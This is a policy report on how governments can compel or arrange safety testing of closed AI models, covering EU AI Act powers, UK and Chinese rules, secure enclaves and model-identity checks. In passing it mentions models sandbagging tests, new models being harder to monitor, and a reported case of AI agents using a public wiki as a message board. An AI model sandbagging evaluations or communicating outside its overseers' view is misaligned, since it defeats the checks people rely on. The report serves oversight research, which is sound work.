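On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party completed a seven-month investigation of Chinese AI models, mainly open-weight ones. Their non-binding recommendations fall under five aims: building American alternatives, finding out which models are in use, sharing information about threats, penalising the copying of American models, and working with allies on lasting rules.

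The committees' method may be more useful for closed models than their recommendations. They obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and reviewed internal evaluation records. American companies that pay for a closed Chinese model may have tested it before relying on it, and Congress can subpoena their results. Those tests would be black-box and would probably focus on business problems, but they would give the government some evidence about a model whose developer had refused it access.

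## Legal powers to require access in the EU, the UK and China

EU law lets the European Commission test a company's model even if the company objects. No American law gives CAISI this power. Britain has promised legislation on powerful models since 2024 but has not passed any. In China, companies must file public AI services with the authorities and cooperate with inspections, whether or not they publish the weights.

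### What the AI Act allows

The relevant part of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. The Commission enforces it through the AI Office, and its main powers are in four articles:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | It needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risk |
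| 93 | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the developer | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The AI Office would normally begin with Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the records that developers must keep of how they trained and tested a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, because without reliable information the AI Office can't tell whether a developer is meeting its duties. But the records mostly describe tests that the developer chose and ran.

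Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own tests if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance. It can also test a model to investigate "systemic risks", which are dangers large enough to matter across the EU, such as major cyberattacks. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation, but the AI Office doesn't have to wait for one. Either way, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

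Only the most capable models count as having systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can designate other models based on evidence such as their test results or number of users.

Article 92 provides for access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code would be of limited use without the weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, is more specific. It lets the Commission ask for access to the weights and the hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs that would record the tests.

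On paper, employee-level access with logging switched off gives evaluators most of what they would gain by downloading a model. Employee-level access would presumably include fine-tuning, so evaluators could train away refusals or try to stop a model from sandbagging. Switching off the logs would protect secret test questions, although the AI Office would need to inspect the developer's systems to confirm that they were off.

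The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the broad wording when it appeared in draft. A developer might argue in court that EU lawmakers agreed only to source code access and that the Commission added the weights. The Commission probably has the better argument, because the word "including" makes source code only one example. The regulation does not specify whether evaluators could take a copy of the weights away or would have to use them on the developer's servers.

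The AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the scientific panel. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and the model's developer can object to the choice. This could shrink an already small pool of qualified experts, because the people who know most about testing leading models have often worked with their developers.

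Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for refusing access alone. The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined 15% of its turnover. The Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

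### Testing before release

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, though the EU AI Act is less clear. Article 92 sets no earliest date for a test, but Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model from the Act before the model goes on the market. A developer could cite that exemption to refuse evaluators access to an unreleased model.

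The Commission could reasonably argue that it may examine models before release. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so some duties clearly begin before release. Under the July regulation, the Commission can also issue an urgent order to keep a model off the market if it has initial evidence of an infringement and sees a risk of serious damage. It would be odd if the Commission could block a model it was not allowed to examine.

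The AI Office has a stronger claim to test an unreleased update of a model that is already on sale, because the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers, treats later versions built on the same main training run as part of the same model. But the Act does not require developers to wait for the AI Office's approval before a launch, and a formal evaluation could easily start too late. If the AI Office first has to request documents and find them insufficient, a developer that releases a new model every few weeks may already have replaced the model the Office wanted to test.

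### Enforcement since August 2026

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. EU lawmakers had amended the Act shortly before, mainly to give companies more time to comply with other rules. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Commission's online edition of the Act, current to 27 July 2026, marks no changes to the four articles on access and penalties.

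The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 developers. One set of questions covered safety and security, and another covered copyright and transparency. Most recipients were not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

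The European Commission says the AI Office generally prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and can use its formal powers if those fail. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a formal request in August, though it was talking to both.

The Commission's language became harsher after OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models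 are harder to monitor.

There is no public sign that the AI Office had used Article 92 by early December. Three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders in an open letter to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' statements about computing use and test results. ENISA was already testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but it is separate from the AI Office and negotiated its access to Mythos 5.

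### Whether closing a model changes the developer's duties

Withholding the weights of a model with systemic risk makes little difference to the developer's duties. Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from documenting them for regulators and for companies that build on them, but not if the models have systemic risk. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not the weights are public.

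A less capable model can lose the open-source exemption if its developer stops releasing its weights, which may mean more paperwork for the developer. But many open-weight models never qualified, because the licence has to let people use, change and share the model freely. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or restrict very large users, so Meta's Llama licences would probably fail.

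The AI Office can download an open-weight model without using Article 92, but it needs the developer's cooperation or a formal request to get a closed one. However, withdrawing a model under Article 93 is much more effective if the model is closed, and the same would be true of an American ban.

### The Code of Practice and Meta

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers models with systemic risk. Signatories have to bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators as well as run their own tests.

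The Code calls for much deeper access than outside evaluators usually get. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code's examples, which include a model's activations and gradients, its chain of thought, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code also gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission, which would partly solve the secrecy problem.

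A signatory can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as one it has already shown to be acceptable. This avoids repeated work on minor updates, but the signatory makes the comparison itself, and a small amount of extra training can greatly improve a model's hacking ability. The second is when the signatory has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

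The Code gives no particular government a right to test models. A developer could choose UK AISI or a little-known private company as its outside evaluator. The AI Office has been developing a way to score evaluators' qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposal in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

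Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not exempt it from the Act. It has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying, and the AI Office can still demand access to Muse Spark if Meta offers the model in the EU. But because Meta has not accepted the Code's terms on outside evaluators, the AI Office would have fewer commitments to hold Meta to before using formal powers. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies that have not signed should expect more requests for information and access. The Commission must also take a company's Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, but Meta has none to cite.

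### Britain's promised law

The British government set up AISI in 2023 without statutory powers and said that the institute was not a regulator. AISI can ask for a model but can't compel a developer to provide it.

In its manifesto for the 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. That July the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in vaguer terms and named no bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he expected a law within a year that would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make AISI more independent of ministers.

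Ministers postponed the bill in 2025 and began discussing a broader one that would also cover copyright. By early December 2026, AISI was still part of a government department and still had no legal right of access.

A law could specify terms that developers now set themselves, such as how much notice AISI gets, which version it receives and how long it can keep testing. It would also provide a penalty for refusing access, which the earlier numerical example suggests is most needed when outsiders can't test a model at all. Britain has a partial precedent in the Online Safety Act 2023, which lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require online services to test their algorithms while its staff watch remotely.

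The main argument against a law is that AISI might lose more cooperation than it gained. Developers that had to give AISI access might let lawyers handle its requests and provide only the minimum. They might also tell AISI less about problems if they feared its findings would lead to a fine. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a company could delay a British launch without losing much revenue.

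AISI's record gives this argument some support. In April 2026, without any legal powers, it published its results on Mythos Preview, a model to which the EU apparently had no access at the time. But the EU's powers were not yet in force, and AISI had a strong technical team and existing relationships, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a British law would do.

A reserve power seems the best compromise. AISI could keep working by agreement and use the law only when a developer refused access, much as the AI Office starts with compliance dialogues. Ministers could also give the power to a separate regulator, so that AISI's researchers would not have to punish the companies they work with. Neither arrangement would prevent another dispute like the one with the White House in September 2026. A British law would be easiest to enforce on a developer with staff and computers in the UK, such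 as Google DeepMind.

### China's filing and assessment rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. A company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if it offers the mainland public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. Companies must cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give officials the technical help they need.

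These duties apply to services offered to the public, whether or not the company publishes the model's weights. If Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max to the Chinese public without publishing its weights, the CAC still has the power to inspect the service, but foreign governments cannot download the model.

The assessments mainly look for the 31 risks listed in a Chinese technical standard from 2024, including political content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of privacy. The company must draw at least 1,000 test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

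Pass marks like these may be suitable for checking offensive or politically forbidden answers, but they would be far too low for weapons, because a model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon one time in ten would be extremely dangerous. The 2024 standard lists malware, biological and chemical weapons, and models that could deceive people or copy themselves as risks developers should pay attention to, but sets no specific test for these abilities.

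Officials also do some testing themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that the CAC asked companies' models large numbers of questions, and an employee of one company said officials had worked from its conference room. Such tests show how a model answers questions but would reveal little about whether it could break into a network.

The CAC publishes the names of services that complete the filing process but not their detailed test results. There is no public evidence that it routinely fine-tunes models, reads their internal activity, or tests them without filters, though its power to demand technical help may be broad enough to cover all three. China's National Intelligence Law also requires organisations to support intelligence work, so another part of the state could probably obtain a model's weights. Outsiders don't know how often that happens, if at all, or whether the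 CAC would see the results.

The filing rules also have a gap, because they exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. They therefore probably don't cover MiniMax's internal model, MIM, and might not cover the cyber edition of M4, which MiniMax reserves for selected institutions. The authorities could still learn about the cyber edition from the institutions that use it. The security review that Chinese legal experts proposed in May 2026 might close this gap if it covered advanced models regardless of who uses them.

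### A closed Chinese model in Europe

Suppose a Chinese developer sells European businesses access to a closed model that runs on servers in China. The model took more than 10^25 calculations to train, and the company's worldwide turnover is €400 million.

The AI Act applies because the company offers the model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The company must notify the Commission about the model, assess the model's systemic risks and, under Article 54, appoint a representative in the EU before the launch. If it has not signed the Code of Practice, it must show in some other way that it complies.

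The AI Office could then demand the company's test results and other records under Article 91. Suppose the records contain good scores on public hacking benchmarks but nothing on whether the model can attack a whole company network. The AI Office could buy an ordinary account and test this itself, but it would face all the drawbacks of using a foreign company's API.

After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office uses Article 92 to ask for a version of the model without filters, access to the weights, permission to fine-tune, and no logging of its tests. If the company agrees, evaluators could work remotely on its servers, or the company could install a copy in Europe. Remote testing would leave the AI Office unsure whether it was testing the same model that customers use and whether logging was off.

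Even if the company wanted to agree, it might need Beijing's permission. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is uncertain whether the law would cover a model's weights or a test by the Commission, but a cautious company would probably ask first. China could also adopt the limits on overseas access that it discussed in 2026.

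If the company refused, the Commission could fine it up to €15 million, the higher of that amount and 3 per cent of its €400 million turnover (€12 million). The Commission could try to collect the money from the company's European bank accounts or from customers' unpaid bills. A company with few assets in Europe might not pay, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce the fine.

Under Article 93, the Commission could also require the company to withdraw the model from the EU. It would not need to finish an evaluation first, because the power to restrict or withdraw a model is separate from the power to order safeguards after a test. If the company ignored this order too, national authorities could pressure European businesses that resell the model. Individual users might still reach the service through a foreign account.

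The Commission could not seize weights held on servers in China or send evaluators there without permission. The company could leave the European market and keep selling the model elsewhere. An attacker in another country could use the model against a European hospital, and the AI Office would still not know whether it could break into the hospital's network.

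## Technical ways to test a model without publishing its weights

A developer can keep a model's weights private and still give evaluators much of what they would get by downloading them. The table lists six ways to do this, roughly in order of how demanding they are.

| Option | What it restores | Who has to trust whom | Main cost | Use on leading closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Richer API | Output probabilities, further training, some internal activity | Evaluators trust the developer's servers | Engineering, and some risk to design secrets | Partial |
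| Reduced-safeguard version | Tests without refusals | Evaluators trust that the model is otherwise the same, and the developer trusts them not to misuse it | Preparing and guarding the version | Common |
| Evaluators inside the company | Internal activity, plus documents and staff | The developer trusts its visitors, who trust its machines | Staff time on both sides | Yes, by METR |
| Copy in a government facility | Nearly everything | The developer trusts the government | Hardware and strong security | No public case |
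| Secure enclave | Secret questions, and potentially training and internal activity | Both trust the chip makers and the software | Legal work and code review | Pilots on a small Google model |
| Cryptographic proof | Evidence of which model gave an answer | Both trust the mathematics and the proof software | Very heavy computing | No known case |

### Graded access

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (October 2023), Bucknall and Trager asked how much access outside researchers need. Under structured access, a developer gives researchers the minimum their work requires, usually through a special API. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research, interviewed AI researchers, and sorted access into five kinds: collecting a model's answers, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internal workings, modifying them, and seeing background information such as the training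 data.

"Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models" (2023) found that collecting a model's answers was enough for many evaluations at the time, but the people interviewed for it thought that evaluators would need to go beyond studying behaviour. The paper recommended a "research API" that would identify the exact model, keep old versions available, show output probabilities and allow fine-tuning. The API would also offer families of related models, so that a researcher could, for example, compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

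In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test results |

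The levels are meant to clarify what the EU's Code of Practice means by "appropriate" access, but they have no legal force. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes.

The step from black-box access (AL1) to grey-box access (AL2) may matter most to a government. AL1 can include a version of the model with reduced safeguards, so it could be enough to get past refusals. But fine-tuning the model on the evaluators' own data requires AL2, and that kind of training removed sandbagging in the auditing game described earlier.

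The suggested uses are somewhat circular, because a developer would have to know how capable a model is before deciding how deeply outsiders may test it. It would be safer to start at AL2 and drop to AL1 only if a few quick tests showed little change from the previous model.

Evaluators also need time to use their access. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

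### Richer APIs and reduced-safeguard versions

Some ordinary APIs already return more than text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025, OpenAI's and DeepSeek's APIs could return the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens, while Anthropic's returned none. Evaluators can use these probabilities to find rare but dangerous answers.

Developers have reason to be cautious about sharing output probabilities, because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's design, such as its size. Several providers removed or restricted one API feature after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full set of output scores.

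An API can also offer fine-tuning. The evaluators upload examples, the developer's servers train a copy of the model on them, and the evaluators test the copy. To study the model's internal activations, evaluators could send the developer a probe, a simple classifier that can look for signs of deception, and receive only its readings. This would reveal less about the model's design than handing over the raw activations.

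None of this keeps the test questions secret from the developer, because the tests still run on the developer's servers. Evaluators also have to trust that the developer ran the training they asked for.

A version with reduced safeguards is easier to provide, and American developers already supply such versions to CAISI and UK AISI. The main danger is that an evaluator, or someone who stole an evaluator's login details, could use the model to help attack a real network. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and records of everything evaluators do. The developer could also use those records to see what the evaluators were testing, so the two sides would have to agree on who can read them.

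### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators working at the developer's offices can use white-box methods without moving the weights. METR's project at Anthropic shows that a leading developer will let outsiders in for weeks at a time, although METR did not run a government-style capability test.

Other industries have long let inspectors see valuable secrets. They use background checks, escorts, supervised reading rooms, and bans on connecting outside devices. These measures work less well for protecting what inspectors remember. An evaluator who visits several AI companies might unintentionally pass one company's methods on to another.

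On-site work takes up much of the evaluators' time, and the developer has to provide people to supervise visitors and answer their questions. A government with a few dozen qualified evaluators could not do this for every model.

The company also controls the machines its visitors use. It could record their questions or give them a different model from the one it plans to sell. A government worried about either possibility would need its own copy of the model or a way to check the machines.

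### A copy in a government facility

If the developer installs the weights on government computers, evaluators can do almost everything they could with a public download. They would also need the developer's software for running the model, which is often secret too.

A well-funded institute could obtain the hardware to run a large model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies about 1 terabyte. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the usable memory of one Nvidia B200 chip as 183 gigabytes. A server with eight of these chips has about 1.46 terabytes, enough for the weights and some working memory.

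Trust is the harder problem, because the developer would have to believe that the government could keep out foreign spies and that other agencies would not use the model for their own hacking. Government evaluators are still improving their security. On 1 October 2026, AISI published an update on recent security changes to its frontier AI evaluations and the work that remained.

No developer is publicly known to have given a government such a copy of a closed frontier model. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that direct access to weights mostly goes to evaluators with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees. They know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model so that it could keep its test questions secret.

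### How an enclave test works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator cannot read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that never leaves the hardware. A developer can therefore load its weights and a government can load its test questions into the same machine without either seeing what the other loaded.

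Both sides first need to know what software the enclave is running, since a malicious program could copy the secrets out. In a process called remote attestation, the chip produces a hash of the software, a short code calculated from its files. Changing even one character of the software gives a different hash. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it, and anyone can check the signature.

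A government test could go like this:

1. The developer or the government rents a server with an enclave and starts the agreed software. Whoever rents it can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides ask the enclave for a signed hash and compare it with the one they expect. If the software's source code is public, each side can build its own copy and calculate the expected hash independently.
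3. Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run. Nothing runs until both approve.
4. The developer encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can decrypt them, and sends them in.
5. The government does the same with its test questions.
6. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test, and sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients.
7. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

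The third step is difficult because the code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. These operations would be basic ones that cannot send data out of the enclave, such as adding two tables of numbers. The reviewer would not learn how the developer had combined them, but would know that the hidden code could not leak the questions.

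The arrangement still depends on trusting the chip maker and the cloud company, which could break the protection by working together. Attackers also sometimes find flaws in the hardware. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists several known kinds of attack, including some that infer secrets from side effects of a chip's activity. An enclave in a government building would give the government physical control of the machine, but a developer might then worry more about physical attacks.

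### Limiting what leaves the enclave

The two sides can also limit the size of the results. Suppose the weights occupy 1 terabyte, or 10^12 bytes, and the enclave may release only 1 megabyte, or 10^6 bytes. Even if the evaluators' code secretly tried to copy the weights into the results, it could get out at most

10^6 / 10^12 = one millionth

of that amount of data. The limit has to cover all tests together, because a thousand separate tests with 1 megabyte each could release a thousandth.

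Limiting the size of the results protects the weights only because the weights are so large. A megabyte can hold a book of more than 150,000 words, enough to describe the developer's training methods or the design of its model. A thousand test questions of 500 characters each take up half a megabyte, so a program written to leak them could also send the developer the government's entire test. To protect these smaller secrets, both sides have to check the content of the results as well as their size.

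A strict limit on how much data can leave the enclave also makes the test less informative. If only a score leaves, evaluators can't read the transcripts to see whether the model refused, misunderstood the task or lacked the skill. At about four characters per token, the transcript of a 10-million-token hacking run would be about 40 megabytes. Evaluators could ask for a higher limit, which would still be tiny compared with the size of the weights, or have an approved program summarise the transcripts inside the enclave.

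### Pilots with OpenMined

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for working with data its owner can't share, tried the method in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, the trial used harmless stand-ins for the secrets. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public biology dataset replaced AISI's questions.

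In the pilot, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds, about 4% of that time. People spent nearly all the rest proposing, reviewing and approving the code. A real test would have more code to review. The pilot also did not hide the model's design from the evaluators.

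*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) reports that outside evaluators tested a proprietary Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

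AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves, so they were not limited to a single score. This was the first known case of an enclave protecting both one organisation's secret model and another's secret test. The same method would let a government institute like Singapore's keep its tests secret from the developer, as it can with public weights but not with an ordinary API.

The protection in this pilot was weaker than in the ideal procedure. Google's engineers would have had to rewrite much of the software that runs Gemini to make all of it open to inspection, and they judged this too difficult for the project. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. The evaluators also could not rebuild every part of the system software to check its hash, and relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation.

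Google owned the model, the cloud and part of the checking process, so the evaluators still had to trust Google while trying to hide their prompts from it. Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google "cannot see" the prompts is therefore a little too strong. A future test would be more convincing if it ran on another company's cloud and an independent service checked the attestation.

The model was also much smaller than Google's best. It ran on one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, less than a twelfth of what a trillion-parameter model would need at one byte per parameter. The pilots used only prompts and answers. Nobody fine-tuned the model, read its activations or had it attack a simulated network. An enclave could in principle run approved code for all three, but each would require more review.

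On 27 March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement on the technology. CAISI and OpenMined will study how to run evaluations when the model, data or test questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards. The agreement gives CAISI no access to any developer's model, and as of early December, NIST had listed no later publication about the work.

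### The computing cost of enclaves

Encryption slows a model down, but on recent chips the effect is small:

| Measurement | Hardware | Overhead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asad and Grunseid, answering prompts | Up to eight Nvidia B200s | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight Nvidia B200s | 10–13% |
| Cai and colleagues, 64 requests at once | One Nvidia H100 | 2.9% |
| Cai and colleagues, one request at a time | One Nvidia H100 | 15% |

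Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but Cai and colleagues, who are university researchers, got a similar result for a busy server. Poor configuration can raise the overhead to 30–40%. None of these studies measured a model spread across several servers, as the largest models may need to be. OpenMined has warned that the timing of messages between many chips could reveal secrets about a model.

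A 3% overhead hardly matters for a government test. It would add about $140 to the $4,600 cost of the 100 simulated network attacks in the earlier example. The lawyers and engineers who have to agree on the test would cost far more. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

Older figures can make enclaves look impractical because they include the added cost of using ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small Llama model in an enclave that could use only ordinary processors, at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. Without an enclave, running the model cost $2.61 on ordinary processors and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Using ordinary processors therefore raised the cost about 22 times, while adding the enclave raised it only about 2.2 times.

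### Checking that customers get the tested model

A developer could pass a test with one model and then sell an updated or compressed version. When the weights are public, anyone can check for this by comparing the service with the original model, but evaluators of a closed model need another way.

A hash can identify a model's weights, just as it identifies an enclave's software. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an enclave runs the test and signs a record containing the score and the hashes of the weights and the test. A public log stores the record. When the developer later loads a model into another enclave to serve customers, that enclave calculates the hash of the weights again and stops if it doesn't match the one in the record. Each customer can then get a signed statement that the answer they received came from the tested weights.

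If the developer compresses the model, every hash changes. Schnabl and colleagues address this by compressing the model inside an enclave, which certifies that the smaller version came from the original. The certificate doesn't show that the two versions behave alike, so evaluators should still test the one customers use. Models with the same weights may also run with different filters.

This would work only if the developer ran its public service in enclaves. Otherwise, it could publish the hash of the tested model and serve a different one without outsiders knowing.

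Evaluators can also compare two models' answers statistically, without seeing any weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy and from the public service, then counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position.

As a simplified example, suppose two 50-token answers from the trusted copy match in 12 positions on average, as do two answers from the service. If an answer from one and an answer from the other match in only 9 positions, the distance between the models is

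12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

If the models were identical, mixed pairs would also match in about 12 positions and the distance would be close to 0. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, evaluators shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. They conclude that the models differ if at most 5% of the shuffles give a distance of at least 6.

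With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

For a closed model, a government would have to collect the trusted answers during its pre-release test. It should collect them from the version with normal safeguards, because the reduced-safeguard version is supposed to answer differently. After launch, it could buy an ordinary account and repeat the prompts without telling the developer.

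A determined developer could defeat this test. Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy of the model. A developer could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Comparing output probabilities is more sensitive, but the developer can stop providing them. An honest developer may fail the test because the same weights can give slightly different answers on different hardware or software.

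Later methods are cheaper or harder to recognise. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models don't answer randomly, and each gives some answers more often than others, in a pattern that helps identify it. With 40 kinds of question, the method wrongly rejected genuine models and wrongly accepted impostors at the same rate, 7.3%. Collecting all 326,047 answers cost about $34. The prompts look like everyday questions and evaluators can reword them, so a developer would struggle to tell that they are tests.

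This error rate is for telling different models apart, and small changes to a single model may be harder to spot. Bruckner also excluded models that always reason before answering, which may include some of the models governments most want to check. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a method for services that show summaries of a model's reasoning, in which a trusted auditor holds secret information for checking the summaries.

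Statistical checks are best at catching careless or undisclosed changes, and a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of AI models and warns that a pass does not certify that the service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers collected.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. An AI developer would first publish a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. The developer could then prove that a particular answer came from running those weights on a particular prompt. Anyone could check the proof without trusting a chip maker or a cloud company.

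Such a proof could show that the developer used the same weights in the government's test and in its public service. It would not show that the test was good, that the model performed as well as it could, or that the developer had no stronger model elsewhere. In the usual arrangement, the developer would also see the government's questions, because it has to run the model on them to produce the proof.

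The main obstacle is the amount of computation this kind of proof requires. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave method, and Cai and colleagues also report substantial overhead for large language models. Neither paper gives a figure for the overhead on a frontier model. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the computation it covered, proving a two-hour hacking run would take about 83 days.

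Developers could reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of answers. Suppose a developer secretly used another model for 20% of its answers, the proportion that defeated the statistical test. If an auditor picked 20 answers at random and demanded a proof for each, the chance of picking at least one substituted answer would be

1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 98.8%.

The developer could not produce a valid proof for that answer. It would have to record its answers before learning which ones the auditor had picked; otherwise, it could replace the suspicious ones. This might eventually make proofs practical for checking a model's identity, but enclaves are much closer to being usable for keeping test questions secret.

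### Why the developer still has to agree

A government can test a model covertly through a public API, but the other options depend on the developer building the richer API, admitting the visitors, putting its weights into the enclave or generating the proofs. A law can require this, if the government can enforce it.

The earlier formula for the developer's choice gives a sense of how much technology could help. In that example, a developer with a completely closed model refused testing unless it expected a penalty of at least 15. An enclave can protect the model's weights from evaluators, but the developer would still risk an accurate, unfavorable finding. If better technology removed the whole cost of delay and staff time, the developer would still lose 20 from that risk and gain only 15, so the penalty would have to be at least 5.

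Enclaves could be most useful between countries that distrust each other. If Alibaba agreed to let Britain's AISI test Qwen4-Max in an enclave, Alibaba could keep its weights secret and AISI could keep its questions off Alibaba's servers. They could rent the machine in a third country. But the enclaves in OpenMined's pilots used chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, all American companies. Alibaba would have to believe that the US government could not force those companies to help it break the enclave's protection. The Chinese government might also have to approve the test.
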